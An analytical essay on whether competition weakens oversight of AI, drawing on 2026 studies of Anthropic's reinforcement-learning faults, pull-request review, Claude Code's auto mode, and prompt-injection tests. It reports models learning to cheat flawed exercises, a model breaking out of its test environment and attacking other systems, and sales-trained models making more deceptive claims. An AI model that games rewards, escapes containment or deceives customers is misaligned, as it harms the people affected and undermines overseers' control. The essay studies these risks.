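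Anthropic's record before the July incidents supports this explanation. By spring 2026, it was creating reinforcement learning exercises faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious exercises, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its exercises for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than a tenth of the exercises.

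To test what such faults could do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 flawed exercises. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models behaved much less badly. The company had therefore been right to worry about the exercises, but it had not fixed all the faults, and it suspects that the remaining ones contributed to its own incidents.

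The backlog is good evidence for Catalini and colleagues' argument that checking becomes scarce as the work gets cheaper. Rivalry may have made Anthropic hurry, but Anthropic does not say so in its account. It made the repair before any public incident and before any customer could have complained. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams paused most new features.

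A monopolist would have had many of the same reasons to pause and make repairs, because a model that learns to cheat is less useful to its owner with or without competitors. The pauses and repairs show that developers respond to evidence of danger to themselves or others, but not that competition made them respond.

### Asking to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours.

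In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Anthropic had long hoped for a "race to the top" in which AI companies would compete on safety. Amodei now thought that investing in safety was not enough and that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. This is a significant concession, because his company's strategy had relied on a version of the discipline claim.

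He proposed that developers give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that those countries' governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes his warning that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, which protects customers from cartels but may also make a slowdown harder.

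These appeals show that people inside the companies believe rivalry limits how far any one company can slow down. They are better placed than outsiders to know, but they also have interests of their own. A general slowdown would lengthen the leader's advantage. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and every developer then works at half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the same point. Karpf points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for a general slowdown.

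This explanation is less complete because Amodei's rivals supported him too. Altman agreed that developers needed to slow down, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call. But endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing.

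Governments showed little interest in slowing down. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Because states are competing as well as companies, a limit on American developers alone would leave part of the pressure in place.

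The developers' offer to admit outside evaluators is stronger evidence of their intentions than the appeals are, because it exposes them to scrutiny. Anthropic committed first, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside each company could also confirm to rivals that a training run had stopped, which Anthropic's rival could not see when Anthropic paused in August.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei still defended the race to the top, and claimed that Anthropic had sometimes given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi accepts that this has happened at times, but objects that Anthropic has to build ever more powerful systems to stay at the front, which makes other companies hurry too. He argues that a developer could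 also set a good example from second place, where it would put less pressure on the others.

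## What firms that use AI agents did

Most firms that delegate to AI agents rent them from a developer and decide how much of the agents' work to check. The most detailed records of these checks come from programming, where software logs every change and every review.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

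The average active developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46 percent to AI, after controlling for changes that affected all developers in the same month. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Scaled to 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, the study's figures imply roughly this:

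| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote comments | 390 | 650 |
| Approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Did not look | 110 | 990 |
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many went without any human review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to check in each one. AI reviewed much of what people didn't, and the share of pull requests it looked at rose from about 19 percent before the target to 84 percent.

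The target gave engineers a reason to skimp on review, because an hour spent reading a colleague's code added nothing to their own count. He and colleagues do not say whether pressure from rivals led the firm to set the target, and a monopolist that wanted more output could have set the same one.

Over the period, the share of pull requests with comments fell by almost half, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If reviewers' comments had been preventing many changes that would immediately break the product, reverts should have risen. Either the comments had prevented few such changes, or the AI reviewers and automatic tests now caught them. In both cases, the company used less human effort per change without losing more to obvious faults, so its agency costs per change may have fallen.

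Reverts are a poor measure of other faults. Programmers often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and they don't revert security holes they haven't found. Code that works but is hard to understand slows later work without causing a revert. Rapid growth in pull requests also lowers the measured share of reverts. The company's pull requests grew by about 9 percent a month, so if reverts came a month after the original change on average, their share would look about 8 percent lower than it really was.

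He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-written changes. In the two weeks after merging such a change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. The researchers read all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that quality may have suffered in ways they could not measure.

Human review had meanwhile become a source of delay. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. Towards the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

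### Where the extra code went

Customers buy working software, so a firm can merge twice as many code changes without selling more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reached users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

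Developers who used every generation of AI tools, including agents that work unattended, recorded 180 percent more changes to their code. They submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install).

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage, output is

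(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work that AI supplies and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply of AI work raises it by only 26 percent.

By the same formula, a firm might become more tempted to cut review short. Before AI, doubling the productivity of human effort would also have raised output by 21 percent. Once AI work is practically unlimited, it would double output. If the human effort consists of review, a firm whose reviewers approve changes twice as fast gets that increase at once, while any harm from reading less carefully comes later. This adds to Catalini and colleagues' argument that the relative cost of verification is rising, because a firm that checks slowly loses potential output as well as paying the checkers' wages.

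However, deciding what to build and preparing the launch could also limit releases, and the study does not separate these steps from checking. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience also rose. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not yet found them.

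On average, then, the extra software attracted no extra use, which weakens the case for skipping review to ship more. Some firms may still have gained, since a developer who released faster could have taken users from others while total use stayed the same. The study doesn't record how carefully each developer checked the code, so it doesn't show whether the careless ones did better.

### How often people let agents act alone

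Programmers can check an agent's actions both before and after it takes them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user turned these requests off. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

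Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for less experienced users, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. Some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who had bad experiences may also have given up before they became experienced users.

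Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Sensible supervisors would likely intervene less as an agent improved, so the fall alone is not a sign of neglect.

Other figures look more like neglect, though users may be choosing what to check carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. Most permission requests concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified, and an objection to a plan is more likely to matter.

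Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid software testers would notice a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own company's data might refuse more often.

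Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI system blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked. Using both checks would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People and software tended to miss the same commands, although 6 cases are too few to measure the overlap well.

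The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review important changes to systems that customers depend on. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. As with the bank's automatic check, control may improve even though people are less involved, especially in the quarter of sessions that had no check.

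Competition between developers may have helped here. Anthropic stopped charging many of its customers for the computing power used by the automatic check, which gives them less reason to switch it off. It also published a comparison with OpenAI's coding agent, in which the testing firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read, such as web pages. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer.

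Anthropic commissioned this test, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Still, a developer that advertises its agents' resistance to attack evidently expects customers to care about it, as the discipline claim predicts. These attacks threaten the customer's own data and money, but a customer has much less reason to pay for protection against harm its agents might do to strangers.

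### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who supervise AI agents for long enough not only get bored with permission requests but also lose the skills and attention that supervision requires. This is a position paper based on other researchers' studies, and it reports no new experiment.

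Mitchell and colleagues start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they are needed. They add studies in which people accepted wrong suggestions from automated systems or took fluent writing for a sign of accuracy. In another study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

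These studies support parts of the argument better than the whole. Brain recordings made during essay writing are poor evidence that programmers who have supervised agents for two years miss more faults than before. Anthropic's testers did get worse as their sessions went on, but a night's sleep might have restored their attention, whereas lost skill would be harder to recover.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine user only has to judge a page, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people's habits to keep up. The Claude Code users who approved less and interrupted more may be an early case of adaptation, though nobody has shown that they interrupted at the right moments.

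If the argument is right, it strengthens the race claim in one respect. A firm that cuts practice for its reviewers saves money now but is worse off later, when it needs a skill that its staff have lost. Other firms may bear part of that harm, because reviewers take their skills, or lack of them, with them when they change jobs.

Weak supervision could also affect the agents. If a developer trains its model on users' approvals, and tired users approve any plan that is short and confident, training will favour such plans whether or not they are sound. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility but do not measure it.

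They suggest that firms plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have people do some of the work without AI. They also advise against output targets that discourage careful reading, such as the one the company in He and colleagues' study had set.

### Agents trained to win customers

Checking matters more if competition changes how the agents behave. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences when selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 customers simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also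 learned to predict the customers' reasons.

They then used a third model to look for harmful content in messages about products, candidates and events that had not appeared in training. These are the results for text feedback:

| Percentage of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
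| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation about the news | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, all but Llama's disinformation about the news, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The increases sound larger when given as percentages of a small base. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of Llama's pitches, about 3 more in every thousand, which the paper's abstract reports as a 14 percent rise alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales. Those two figures also come from different training methods. With text feedback, Llama's share of simulated sales rose by 5.9 percentage points.

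Real people also preferred sales pitches from the version of Llama trained with text feedback, choosing them in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. They only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and did not actually buy anything.

Few of these wins can have come from outright lies, because the checking model found no false claims in about 97 percent of the trained model's pitches. A seller could screen out the pitches with false claims and keep almost all of the gain. In one pitch, the trained model made up a silicone case for a watch, and a program could have caught this by comparing the pitch with the product description. Vague exaggeration, such as praise for "high-quality materials", would be harder to screen out and may have won more customers than the lies did.

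A seller's incentive to prevent false claims depends on who bears the damage. Suppose 1,000 customers each choose between two sellers' pitches, and each sale earns $10. If the trained model wins 562 customers instead of 500, its seller earns $620 more and makes about 3 more false claims. The training remains profitable unless each extra false claim costs the seller about $190 or more in refunds, fines or lost reputation. The customer who receives the wrong case bears the rest of the damage. El and Zou also note that the public typically bears such harm unless a court holds the firm liable.

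A false claim that wins a sale is therefore an external loss, and adds to the seller's agency costs only to the extent that the damage comes back to the seller. An agent that disobeys an instruction to be honest causes the seller a loss if the seller sincerely wanted honest pitches, but not if it wrote the instruction for appearances. The experiment is good evidence that training agents to please customers can harm those customers, but much weaker evidence that it makes agents worse at serving the firm.

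El and Zou also did not vary the amount of competition. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its agent on customers' reactions in the same way, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the results would be with ten rivals than with one.

### Whether firms that check less do better

None of these studies tracks whether firms that monitor their agents closely differ in profits, market share or survival from firms that monitor them less. These studies therefore don't test the central disagreement on firms that use AI agents. The study by He and colleagues followed one company, and they note that estimating the effect of review policy would require comparing several.

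Anthropic comes closest to such a comparison with its report that, among its business customers' staff, those who use auto mode merge about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product and does not describe the comparison as randomised, so the most active programmers may be the ones who switch auto mode on. The figure also measures output, which can rise without any gain in profit, as the marketplace data suggest.

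Evidence from programming may not carry over to other work either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes software as an exception because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge the result. A law firm that dropped human review would have fewer automatic checks to rely on and might not learn of its mistakes for years.

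The staged introduction of auto mode could provide a better test. It became the default for small teams in August 2026 but remained optional for large enterprise clients while their administrators reviewed it. Researchers could compare similar firms in the two groups if they also knew how many rivals each firm had and how much its agents' mistakes cost.

Differences in rare losses would still be hard to detect. Suppose 200 firms monitor closely and each face a 1 percent chance of a serious loss each year, while another 200 monitor little and each face a 2 percent chance. The first group would average two losses a year and the second four. In about 27 percent of years, the first group would have at least as many losses as the second by chance.
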